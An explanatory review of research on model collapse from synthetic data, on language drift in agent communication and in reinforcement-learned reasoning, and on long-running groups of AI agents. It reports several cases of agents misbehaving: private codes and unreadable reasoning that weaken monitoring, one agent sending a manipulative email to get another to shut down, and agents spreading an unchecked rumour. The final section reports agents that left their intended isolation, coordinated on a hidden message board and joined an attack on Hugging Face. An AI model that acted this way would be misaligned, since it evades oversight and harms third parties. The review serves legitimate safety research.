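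Suresh and colleagues show that a word's chance of survival depends on how often it occurs in the original text. A word that occurs five times has a chance of roughly 5–14% of surviving 100 rounds, while one that occurs 500 times has a chance of over 99%. Once a word is missing from one round's text, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it can't return. They nonetheless stress that the process is slow. The number of rounds that a normal distribution lasts grows in proportion to the number of samples, and language models train on enormous samples.

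### Keeping the original data

The example throws away all earlier data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that developers don't work this way. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably with model-written text added to human text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of small language models on children's stories, each on text from the one before. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

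They also proved a limit for linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relationships. With plenty of data in each round, the error after $n$ rounds, as a multiple of the error in the first, is roughly

$$\text{replacing: } n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times as large if new data replaces the old, but less than 1.64 times as large if the data accumulates. The amount of data explains only part of this difference. If each round uses only the latest model's text, but as much of it as the accumulated set would contain, round $i$ adds $1/i$ of the first round's error. The total is then about five times as large after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit.

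The normal distribution behaves similarly. If every round pools its 100 new samples with all the earlier ones, the expected variance falls by one part in $100\,j^2$ in round $j$, instead of one part in 100. After 100 rounds, it is still about 98% of the original, although only 1% of the pool is original data.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used. Fixed text that the loop could not overwrite therefore protected the later models, even though humans had not written it. The protection was incomplete outside language. In models that generate pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

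Later theory mostly supports them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) cites results in which models avoid collapse even when the share of real data shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) also proves, for linear regression, that the error stays bounded when data accumulates. By contrast, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), likewise find that a very small share of synthetic data can cause what they call "strong collapse".

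Much of this conflict is over the meaning of "model collapse", for which *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature. "Strong collapse" means that adding more data stops improving the model, because the synthetic part contributes an error that never averages out. This can happen while the model's error stays well within Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound. It is a serious problem for a developer who hopes that ten times the data will make a much better model, but it is not the progressive decline that the word "collapse" suggests.

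In practice, models train on one another's text as well as their own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. The paper counts natural data and models that no longer change as stable sources. A model's error stays under control if that model and every model upstream of it can be reached from a stable source, either directly or through other models.

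A model can still collapse when one of its sources is good. In one of the paper's examples, a model trains partly on a stable source and partly on text from a second model, which trains only on its own output. The second model's error grows without limit, so the first model collapses too. This assumes that the first model keeps training on whatever it receives. A developer would probably drop a source that had turned to nonsense, but a slow loss of rare words or minority views is much harder to notice without older text for comparison.

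## How the language drifts away from what people can read

RLVR checks only a model's final answer, so the words leading up to it can change freely. The same is true of messages between two models when developers train them together on a task and reward only the result. In *language drift*, a model's wording, or the meanings of its words, move away from human usage. People can no longer check how a model that has drifted reaches its answers, even if its answers are all correct.

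### Two kinds of unreadable text

Some text is unreadable because it contains almost no information, and some because it is in code. When two Claude instances trade single emoji, each message is so predictable that it carries almost no information. A code does carry information, but only readers who know the conventions can understand it, as with a delivery log kept in two-letter abbreviations. Empty repetition mostly wastes time, but a code can contain plans or mistakes that a person would want to know about.

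Strange text that helps a model reason can look the same as text that does nothing. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces some reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its tests. It includes the lines "Ear illusions." and "But forging above", followed by stray quotation marks. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether these lines helped the model reason.

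One way to find out is to remove the text and see whether performance falls. This can mislead, because a model does some computation for every token it writes, so writing more tokens might help whatever the words are. A better check is to replace the text with unrelated text of the same length. The other main test is to give the text to a model that had no part in producing it and ask what it means. The table shows the expected result of each test, ignoring any confusion that the editing itself causes.

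| Type of text | Remove it | Replace it with unrelated text | Show it to a fresh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty repetition | Little change | Little change | Learns almost nothing |
| Thinking time | Worse | Little change | Learns almost nothing |
| Private code | Worse | Worse | Learns little |
| Code that models share | Worse | Worse | Can use it |

### A game in which both players swap two words

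A private code can develop without affecting the reward. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) study this in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* with a very small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who can't see the shape, reads the message and pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square.

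Suppose both players have swapped the two words.

| Shape | Message | Executor pushes | A person would push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | "push blue" | red (correct) | blue (wrong) |
| Square | "push red" | blue (correct) | red (wrong) |

The pair scores 100%, and a person who took over from the executor would score 0%. Two players who used the words normally would also score 100%. Both pairs get the same reward, so training can't favour the human meanings, and nobody can tell from the score that those meanings have been lost.

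To see how a pair might end up there, let $p$ be the probability that the instructor uses the words normally and $q$ the probability that the executor understands them normally. The pair succeeds if both follow the convention or both reverse it:

$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 2q-1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 2p-1$$

Training therefore moves each player towards whatever the other does more than half the time. If both learn at the same rate, $p+q-1$ grows in proportion to its own size, so it keeps its initial sign. A pair that starts with $p+q$ below 1 ends up with the words swapped.

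With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.7$, for example, the pair initially succeeds 38% of the time. The executor understands the words fairly well, but the instructor misuses them so consistently that the executor adapts to the misuse before the instructor corrects it. With $p = 0.4$ and the same executor, the instructor would have adopted the normal meanings instead. The feedback loop magnifies the initial lean, and the reward rises in either case.

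If both players start above one half, they keep the normal meanings, so reward in this game doesn't drive competent English speakers away from English. For the meanings to drift, at least one player has to start out mostly wrong about the words, which is unlikely for "red" but much more likely for rare words in a vocabulary of thousands.

Jacob and colleagues prove that adding a second instructor can prevent the swap. The second instructor starts with the same habits as the first but plays by the opposite rule, with red for the square. Their influences on the executor cancel out at the start, so an executor that mostly interprets the words correctly stays as it is while the instructors adapt to it.

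They then tried this in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the instructor picks from 500 commands that people wrote and the executor controls an army. When a single pair trained only to win, the reward did push a word away from its human meaning, and "swordman" shifted towards meaning a spearman. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so misunderstanding the order helped the pair win.

Training one executor with instructors from three versions of the game reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. The probability of building something other than what the command named, summed over unit types, fell from 2.98 to 1.98. The new executor also won more often with an instructor that imitated people, 60.7% of games compared with 48.4%. But it also won more often with its own instructor, 76.5% compared with 65.7%, so most of that advantage probably comes from playing better rather than understanding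 English better.

### Facebook's negotiating agents

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017), a study led by Mike Lewis at Facebook, made language drift famous. Lewis and his colleagues trained agents to bargain over a set of objects, first by imitating human negotiations and then by practising to get better deals. Once training rewarded the agents for the outcome, their language quickly diverged from English, according to *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019).

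Facebook's researchers treated the drift as an ordinary training problem. They wanted agents that could negotiate with people, which required the agents to keep using English. They therefore kept one of the two agents fixed while the other learned, so the pair couldn't move to new usage together. News stories that summer claimed instead that Facebook had shut down the chatbots because they had invented a secret language.

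The exchange that newspapers printed consisted largely of short phrases, such as "to me", repeated many times. The repetitions might have stood for quantities or meant nothing, and the printed lines fit both readings. Calling the exchange a "secret language" assumes that the repetitions stood for quantities. Changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other agent's offer changed would have helped to show which reading was right.

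### Keeping the English between two translators

Drift is hard to measure in negotiations because nobody knows exactly what an agent meant to say, so Lee and colleagues studied translation instead. One agent translates a French caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first agent's reward is the probability that the second assigns to the correct German. The researchers have a correct English version that neither agent sees during this training, so they can measure how far the first agent's English drifts from it.

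The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With a reward for likely English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

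With the task reward alone, the German improved while the English became garbled. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. The second agent still produced the German for "older man". One pair of agents used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that mentioned a child, although nothing in their training data linked the two words. This is the same effect as in the swap game, with a vocabulary of about 20,000 word pieces.

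The first remedy adds a term for how probable a separate language model finds the message:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{message})$$

where $p_B$ comes from the second agent and $p_{\text{LM}}$ from the language model. This term rewards fluency, not accuracy. Lee and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented example, in which an agent that wants to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" sends the impeccable sentence "democracy is a political system". In practice, their agents started to scatter quotation marks around, because these are common in the text that the language model had learned from.

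The second remedy also rewards messages that let another model identify the picture the caption describes. The picture is outside information because the agents can't change what it shows by agreeing on new words. With both rewards and a language model trained on captions, the English score recovered to 26.2, close to where it started, and Lee and colleagues no longer saw swaps like "punk".

The German also improved with each added constraint, probably because keeping the English readable ruled out many useless codes that the agents would otherwise have had to try.

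### Fluent sentences with private meanings

Agents can drift even if every sentence they send is good English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

- *Structural drift* is a loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker produced "it is camping camping", with many more repetitions of the last word.
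- *Semantic drift* is a change in what words refer to, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground.
- *Pragmatic drift* is a gap between what a listener trained with the speaker takes from a message and what a person takes from it.

A language model can detect the first kind by measuring how probable a message is, and a model that also sees the picture can detect the second. The third is harder to catch because the message may be fluent and true. In one case the speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The two agents had evidently come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the pictures.

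Agents that started without any English and invented their own code picked the right scene 98% of the time, while people who read the same messages were right 50% of the time, which is chance. At the other extreme, the researchers let the speaker choose only from captions that people had written. The more the researchers let the two agents adapt, the better the agents understood each other and the worse people understood them.

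| Parts that learned from the reward | Trained listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's vision | 96% | 88% |

The fall from 92% to 88% is small and could be partly due to chance. The trained listener's eight-point gain is more informative, because people reading the same human sentences did not improve.

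Training with a reward can help human readers. In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, people who read a caption of the target scene from a model trained without a reward picked the right scene 78% of the time. Letting the reward change that model's weights lowered their success to 62%, or 69% with an RLHF-style penalty for moving away from the original model. With the best speaker, success rose to 86%. This speaker drew 20 captions from the unchanged captioning model and used the reward only to learn which one to send, so its wording still came from a model trained on human captions.

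### Seeded iterated learning

These remedies need pictures, human captions or an extra language model. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to do without them. (This is a different Lu from the one behind *The Assistant Axis*.) Their method starts from two agents that have learned from human text, and repeats five steps:

1. Copy the two agents. The copies are the teachers and the originals are the students.
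2. Train the teachers on the task for a limited time, so that they get better at it and drift a little.
3. Have the teacher that writes the messages produce a large number of them.
4. Train the corresponding student to imitate those messages, but only briefly.
5. Let the other student adapt to the first one's new messages, then start again.

The brief imitation in step 4 reduces the drift. A student trained only briefly learns the regular patterns in its teacher's language before the oddities, so new quirks tend to get lost. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

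In the French–English–German game, training on the task alone raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. The method held back drift only while it was running. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and went back to ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

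After the start, this is a closed training loop, because the students learn only from text that their own copies wrote. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), measured the probability that the trained agent assigned to real human translations. The agent wrote fluent English, but it assigned these translations a lower probability than an agent that had kept practising on human text during the task did, so it had become a worse model of how people write.

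Practising on human text also had a drawback. After about 150,000 steps, that agent's English suddenly collapsed, when the two goals began to pull its weights in opposite directions. Making the human text count for more only delayed the collapse. Combining the methods worked best. Teachers practised on human text and students imitated the teachers, which avoided the collapse and gave the highest English score. However, the resulting agent still predicted human translations less well than the one that had practised on human text throughout.

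### What Sullivan and Koller prove

All these agents were tiny by today's standards, and developers had trained them specifically to communicate. Sullivan and Koller ask whether RLVR on ordinary reasoning problems can also cause drift. They look at a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while reasoning, before its final answer. They define drift as the KL divergence between what people would write and what the model writes:

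$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,\,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $z$ a chain of thought and $y$ an answer. $P$ is the probability that a person would write that reasoning and answer, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model would. The unit is the *nat*, which is what natural logarithms give. Nobody can compute $P$, but the proofs only require that it exists. They establish three things:

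1. RLVR puts no upper limit on drift.
2. Supervised training, in which a model imitates example solutions, does put a finite limit on it.
3. Whatever limit someone sets on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward.

The first theorem holds because RLVR rewards correct answers regardless of the reasoning behind them. If a model kept answering correctly but its reasoning were replaced with the text people would be least likely to write, the reward would stay the same, while the drift could become arbitrarily large. The theorem counts any series of models whose reward never falls as a possible training run, even if no real training method would produce it. It therefore shows that the reward allows unlimited drift, but not that training leads to it, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from.

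In supervised training, the examples limit how far the model drifts, because it has to keep assigning them a reasonable probability. The limit in the second theorem could be enormous for long texts, though, because it depends on the largest ratio between how likely people are to write some text and how likely that text is among the examples. The source of the examples also matters, because a model that imitates solutions by another model that has already drifted will learn to write like it.

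### Must better answers mean less readable reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller draw their most worrying conclusion from the third theorem, that developers must accept more and more drift to keep improving models with RLVR and that this makes the models' reasoning harder to monitor. But drift as they define it can grow without any change in the reasoning, so more drift doesn't necessarily mean less readable reasoning.

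Suppose people split evenly between two answers to a question, and a model's reasoning is exactly like theirs. If the model gives the wrong answer with a probability of 0.01, its drift is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}$$

If the model improves and gives the wrong answer with a probability of only 0.0001, the drift rises to 3.91 nats, even though its reasoning is as readable as before. The drift rises because the model has almost stopped making a mistake that people make, and the proof of the third theorem relies only on this. A model that is always right never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite by definition.

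The measure also misses a lot of unreadable text. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, less than half that of the readable model in the example. This is because drift depends mainly on how likely the model is to write what people would write, and very little on what it writes instead. A model that always gave the same clear explanation would have a very high drift, so the measure reflects lost diversity as much as lost readability.

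Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, with no change in the chain of thought, but argue that this still counts as language drift. If a model wrote the usual human reasoning for a problem that people usually get wrong, and then gave the right answer, it would no longer mean by that reasoning what people mean.

This point holds for a model that reasons its way to one answer and then gives another, but a model can improve in other ways. It can choose the sound arguments that some people already make, much as the best speaker in the picture game chose among ordinary captions. It can also find a new argument and put it in plain English, as mathematicians do. Both would increase drift as the formula measures it, though a person could still follow the arguments.

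Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much performance a model loses when its language stays readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't tested the third theorem, and that on some tasks a model may need very little drift to do well. In the translation game, constraints on the language improved the task score. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, and Sullivan and Koller report that a penalty for mixing made the reasoning more readable but harmed performance. They also doubt whether this mixing is drift, because bilingual people switch languages too. A reader who knows both languages could follow the reasoning.

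### RLVR and supervised training compared

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times by having it imitate the solutions.

To measure readability, they cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models tried to guess the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. A guess counted as right if it matched the first model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In the table, a negative readability score means that the RLVR reasoning was harder for these models to follow than the supervised reasoning.

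| Model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Readability of RLVR reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The scores hardly changed when the researchers compared versions of each model with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop writing after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller conclude that RLVR causes drift when a task is new to the model, and causes little when training only brings out a skill the model already has.

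That explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, only one of which already had the skill. Qwen differs from the other two in many ways, and it is also the family that improved when researchers gave it random rewards. The readers were language models instead of people. The supervised reasoning may also have been easier for them to follow because it imitates the solutions in GSM8K, a widely used dataset that could well have been in their training data.

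The drift was also mild. The RLVR models still wrote in English, but their sentences were clumsier and occasionally false. In one problem, Lily has 50 friends, Amy has 20 more than Lily, and the question is how many they have together. Gemma wrote that "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100", added 20, and reached the correct answer of 120. A person could read every word of this and still be misled about how many friends Lily has. Similarly, Llama wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem gave only the cost of grooming it.

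Sullivan and Koller also used the replacement test, swapping each model's chain of thought for one of about the same length from a different problem. Every model became much less likely to give its original answer, so the answers depended on the words in these slightly odd chains of thought, not just on the time spent thinking.

### Unreadable reasoning in large models

Large reasoning models sometimes produce much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller report that a 2025 study by Jose, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages lowered performance considerably, which suggests that some of them are useful.

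The drop in performance when the passages are removed counts against their being empty repetition. It doesn't establish that they are a code, because they might have just given the model more computation before it answered, and because models don't usually continue from a chain of thought with parts missing. Replacing the passages with equally strange ones from other problems would separate these possibilities. If performance recovered, the particular words did not matter.

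People are more likely to encounter a milder form of drift in the text that models write for them. Sullivan and Koller mention "Claudish", a nickname for the peculiar style of Anthropic's Claude models, and a program that translates it into English. One example is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Some users instead tell their models to write in a simplified English designed for technical manuals. Claudish is closer to office jargon than to a code, since a colleague could quickly explain it. It shows that unusual wording also appears outside the chain of thought, although nobody has shown that RLVR caused it.

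Models without any special training can also read some text that people can't. In *Large language models do not always need readable language* (2026), Zhu and colleagues prompted models to compress text to take up less of the context. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, people could no longer read the compressed text, but models understood it almost as well as the original. The compressed text passes the test of the fresh reader, so models share the code, and they had it before anyone rewarded them for using it.

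Language can get shorter and still be readable to people who were there when its abbreviations came into use. Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) trained models to develop shorthand with a partner during a conversation, to make communication with people more efficient.

### From one model's reasoning to messages between models

Other agents usually cannot see a model's chain of thought, so drift there would affect a conversation between agents only if it spread to their messages. This could happen because the same weights produce both. But developers also train models to write answers that people like, which may keep the messages readable while the reasoning drifts.

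A drifted message would also need a reader that understands it. Sullivan and Koller come close to testing this. They had models from separate training runs read one another's chains of thought. The runs used the same starting model, training method and problems, and differed only in their random seeds. The Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR understood one another less well than those with supervised training did, with scores of −0.17 and −0.09. Each run had apparently drifted in its own direction. Qwen, which had hardly drifted, scored +0.56.

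The Llama models didn't find one another's reasoning especially easy to read, so RLVR doesn't seem to lead models towards a common machine language. This makes secret communication between separately trained models less of a concern, but it also means that a similar model may be unable to monitor reasoning that people can't follow. However, the test used chains of thought from very small models, and none of them had written anything for another model to read.

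Two instances of one model have the same weights, so they have drifted in the same direction, and one may understand the other's odd wording without practice. Agents that train together can also develop a code, as the translators and the cartoon players did. Models that companies trained separately have neither advantage, but they can still read text compressed at someone's request to save space.

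To test directly where the agents' conventions come from, researchers could take messages from agents that had worked together for some time and ask several readers the same factual questions about them. If the original partner could answer but a fresh instance of the same model could not, the agents would have developed the convention during their conversation, and a person could learn it by reading the transcript back to where it started. If the fresh instance could answer but a different model could not, the convention would come from the model's weights, and no transcript would explain it. If every model could answer but people could not, replacing one of the agents with another company's model would not make the messages readable.

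## Groups of agents working together for days

Most of the agents described so far answered a question or talked for a few dozen turns. Agents that run for days also save notes, use tools and hear from people. This gives false claims more ways to spread, but it also gives the agents more chances to find facts that contradict them. The evidence on such groups comes from tests in laboratories and companies, a public website and one serious incident. Hardly any of it includes a comparison group, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

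In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents, each with its own virtual computer, email, memory files and a real command line. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents rarely took the initiative, even when instructed to, and people started most of what they did. The researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so their sixteen cases can't show how often such attempts made the agents fail.

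### Conversations that nobody ended

The longest exchange began when a researcher who did not own the agents told two of them, Ash and Flux, to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other had to reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days, until the owner intervened, and used about 60,000 tokens, a fairly slow pace of under 7,000 a day. The instruction required a new question every time and set no stopping point, so the length of the exchange is only weak evidence that the agents were encouraging each other.

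Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a set of instructions for later use. Flux also scheduled a task to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. They did not drift into spiritual talk, possibly because the researcher's opening question about coordination gave them enough to discuss. They also ran on a different model from the Claude instances that reached spiritual bliss.

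The researchers thought of this test after an apparent loop alarmed the owner into shutting Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the agents writing. Someone reading only the agents' messages could easily have reported a spontaneous loop.

In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, because Discord had labelled them with its user ID. It concluded that the two were copies and began posting its source code to compare with the other's. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not intervene. Flux cleared up the confusion on its own after about six minutes.

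Access to facts doesn't prevent this sort of drift if the agents don't consult them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes small shops in the company's offices run by Claudius, a version of Claude. In the second phase, Claudius reported to a chief executive, Seymour Cash, another agent built on the same model. Claudius had a customer database, an inventory that showed what each item had cost, and a web browser. Yet staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence".

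In the published excerpt, Cash celebrates the business going from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius calls this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and replies with its own "ultimate final confirmation". The agents could have checked the $527 against the sales records, but no records could verify the claims of transcendence. Records also can't correct an agent that doesn't consult them. Of the four properties that let an environment correct an agent, only coverage was missing here.

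The capital letters, talk of infinity and celebratory emoji resemble the bliss endings of older Claude models. The shops ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic doesn't say which of them wrote the excerpt, so we can't tell from it whether Sonnet 4.5 still reaches that state. Anthropic also doesn't say how many nights were involved. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with more aggressive prompting.

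### A second opinion from the same model

Anthropic had introduced Cash partly to stop Claudius from giving away too much. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic suspects that the shops became profitable despite Cash, their chief executive, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

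A fixed procedure worked better than a manager. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. Anthropic also changed models and tools during the same phase, so the profits can't show how much any one change contributed.

Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. An employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Neither agent had raised the question of whether the contract was legal, though either could have checked with a web search.

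Shapira and colleagues saw the same weakness in a test of security judgement. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, from his own address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email as a trick. To confirm this, they asked the Discord account and took the reply, "I am still me, your creator", as proof. An impostor in control of the account would have written much the same thing, so the reply had a strength of about 1 and should have left their odds unchanged.

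One agent then noted that the other had also caught the trick, and called this "good redundancy". But both had relied on the same Discord account and ran on the same model, so their agreement added very little evidence. They happened to be right, and nothing during the test exposed the flaw in their reasoning. If the email had been true, they would probably have rejected it just as confidently, because they also dismissed every other form of proof the researcher offered.

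The same pair did better when one of them knew something the other did not. A researcher had separately asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When Andy reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work, and Doug saw that the requests matched. It warned Mira that the researcher was following a pattern, and Mira agreed to stop complying. Unlike the remark about redundancy, Doug's warning contained a fact new to Mira. Mira may still have given way too easily, since it had asked Andy for guidance but accepted Doug's view before any answer from Andy appears in the published exchange.

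They also worked well when running commands on a real computer could show that they were wrong. Doug explained to Mira how to download research papers, and Mira tried the commands. One file was only 1.9 kilobytes, and Mira opened it and found a test to check that visitors were human instead of a paper. Doug suggested another address, which worked. Doug had assumed that Mira's computer was set up like its own, and the failed commands exposed this mistake within a few messages.

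### How rumours and rules travel

An agent can spread a false claim to many people after hearing it only once. In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency in which a named man was trying to harm the owner and others, and asked Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and people outside it, apparently without checking anything, and within minutes several people in the study were asking about the message. Ash also tried to post the claim on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but couldn't because of an unrelated suspension.

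Rules can spread between agents the same way. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for the group, and later added "holidays" to it when agents had to behave in particular ways. Some of these rules were harmless, such as talking like a pirate. On one holiday, agents had to try to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to try to make it do so. Ash also gave the constitution to another agent, Jarvis, and explained its purpose without being told to. The agents had no way to ask why a rule existed or who had last changed it.

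Agents don't pass on everything, though. When a researcher asked one to broadcast a fake system update to other agents, it found the hidden instructions in the message and refused. The rumour may have spread because it seemed to come from the owner, but these are single cases and the requests also differed in other ways.

In Emergence World 2, a company's own simulation from September 2026, agents lived together for 16 days. Accounts differ on whether there were seven or eight parallel worlds. The company reports that the agents passed on false information without checking it and developed a shared slang that observers found hard to follow. Showing the slang to a fresh instance of the same model would help trace where it came from.

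Such results are hard to interpret, as an earlier 15-day study shows. It had five worlds, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. All five began with identical roles and conditions, but their outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population. Models also behaved differently in the mixed world than in the single-model worlds. Because the study had only one world of each type, nobody can tell how much of this was chance.

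### Influence or parallel posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, has many more agents. They can post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. If the agents influence one another, their later posts should depend on what they have read or on the reactions they received. The site could look just as busy even if they were posting without influencing one another.

Li and colleagues found that agents on the site barely adapted to those they interacted with, and call this pattern "interaction without influence". Agents also ignored the community's feedback on their posts. No lasting leaders emerged, and agents often made up the influential accounts they referred to. The agents could talk as if they shared a culture, but the invented accounts suggest that they had no common record of what had happened on the site and did not agree on who belonged to that culture.

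Other studies mostly agree. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises work by Williams and Ferdinand, who found that nearly all active agents became connected within a day but returned each other's attention far less often than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. This matters for feedback because a message can't come back strengthened if nobody answers it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise describes the early activity as closer to agents reacting in parallel and posting with little engagement than to sustained conversation.

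Attention on Moltbook was nevertheless very unequal. According to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), one study found that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of all upvotes. A few posts could therefore have reached a large audience. But an upvote doesn't show that an agent changed its mind or its wording, and Li and colleagues found that influence did not last.

Li and colleagues' measure of vocabulary would also miss some kinds of influence. They counted how many distinct phrases of one to five words appeared for the first time each day and how many disappeared for good. A phrase needed only two occurrences to count, so rare phrases probably dominate the totals. If thousands of agents adopted the same ten slang terms, these rates would hardly change. Their study dates from February, within weeks of the site's opening, so slow changes had little time to appear.

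The role of people is the largest uncertainty. Li and colleagues describe Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. Only agents post, but people may decide what they post. Ash would have published the rumour on Moltbook because a person told it to, and the post would have looked like any other agent's. Owners also choose their agents' initial prompts, so an agent instructed to write about gardening may seem immune to influence because it is following those instructions.

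Outsiders could apparently interfere as well. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of how to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a news report that an exposed database let anyone control any agent on the site. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an analysis of the same weakness by the security company Wiz, which called Moltbook a network that "any human can control". The headlines of these two reports don't show how many posts people steered. Mukherjee and others found that coordinated activity came in concentrated bursts, which could be agents copying one another or a few people directing many agents.

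Moltbook is poor evidence for mutual reinforcement and only moderately good evidence against it. Its agents had little reason to work together, because they had no common task and gained nothing if others adopted their ideas. In an incident at OpenAI, agents had a common task and did gain when others adopted their ideas.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some, usually those whose task had turned out to be impossible, found a way to leave messages for others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and one Redwood Research researcher, reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. Between 8 and 13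 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

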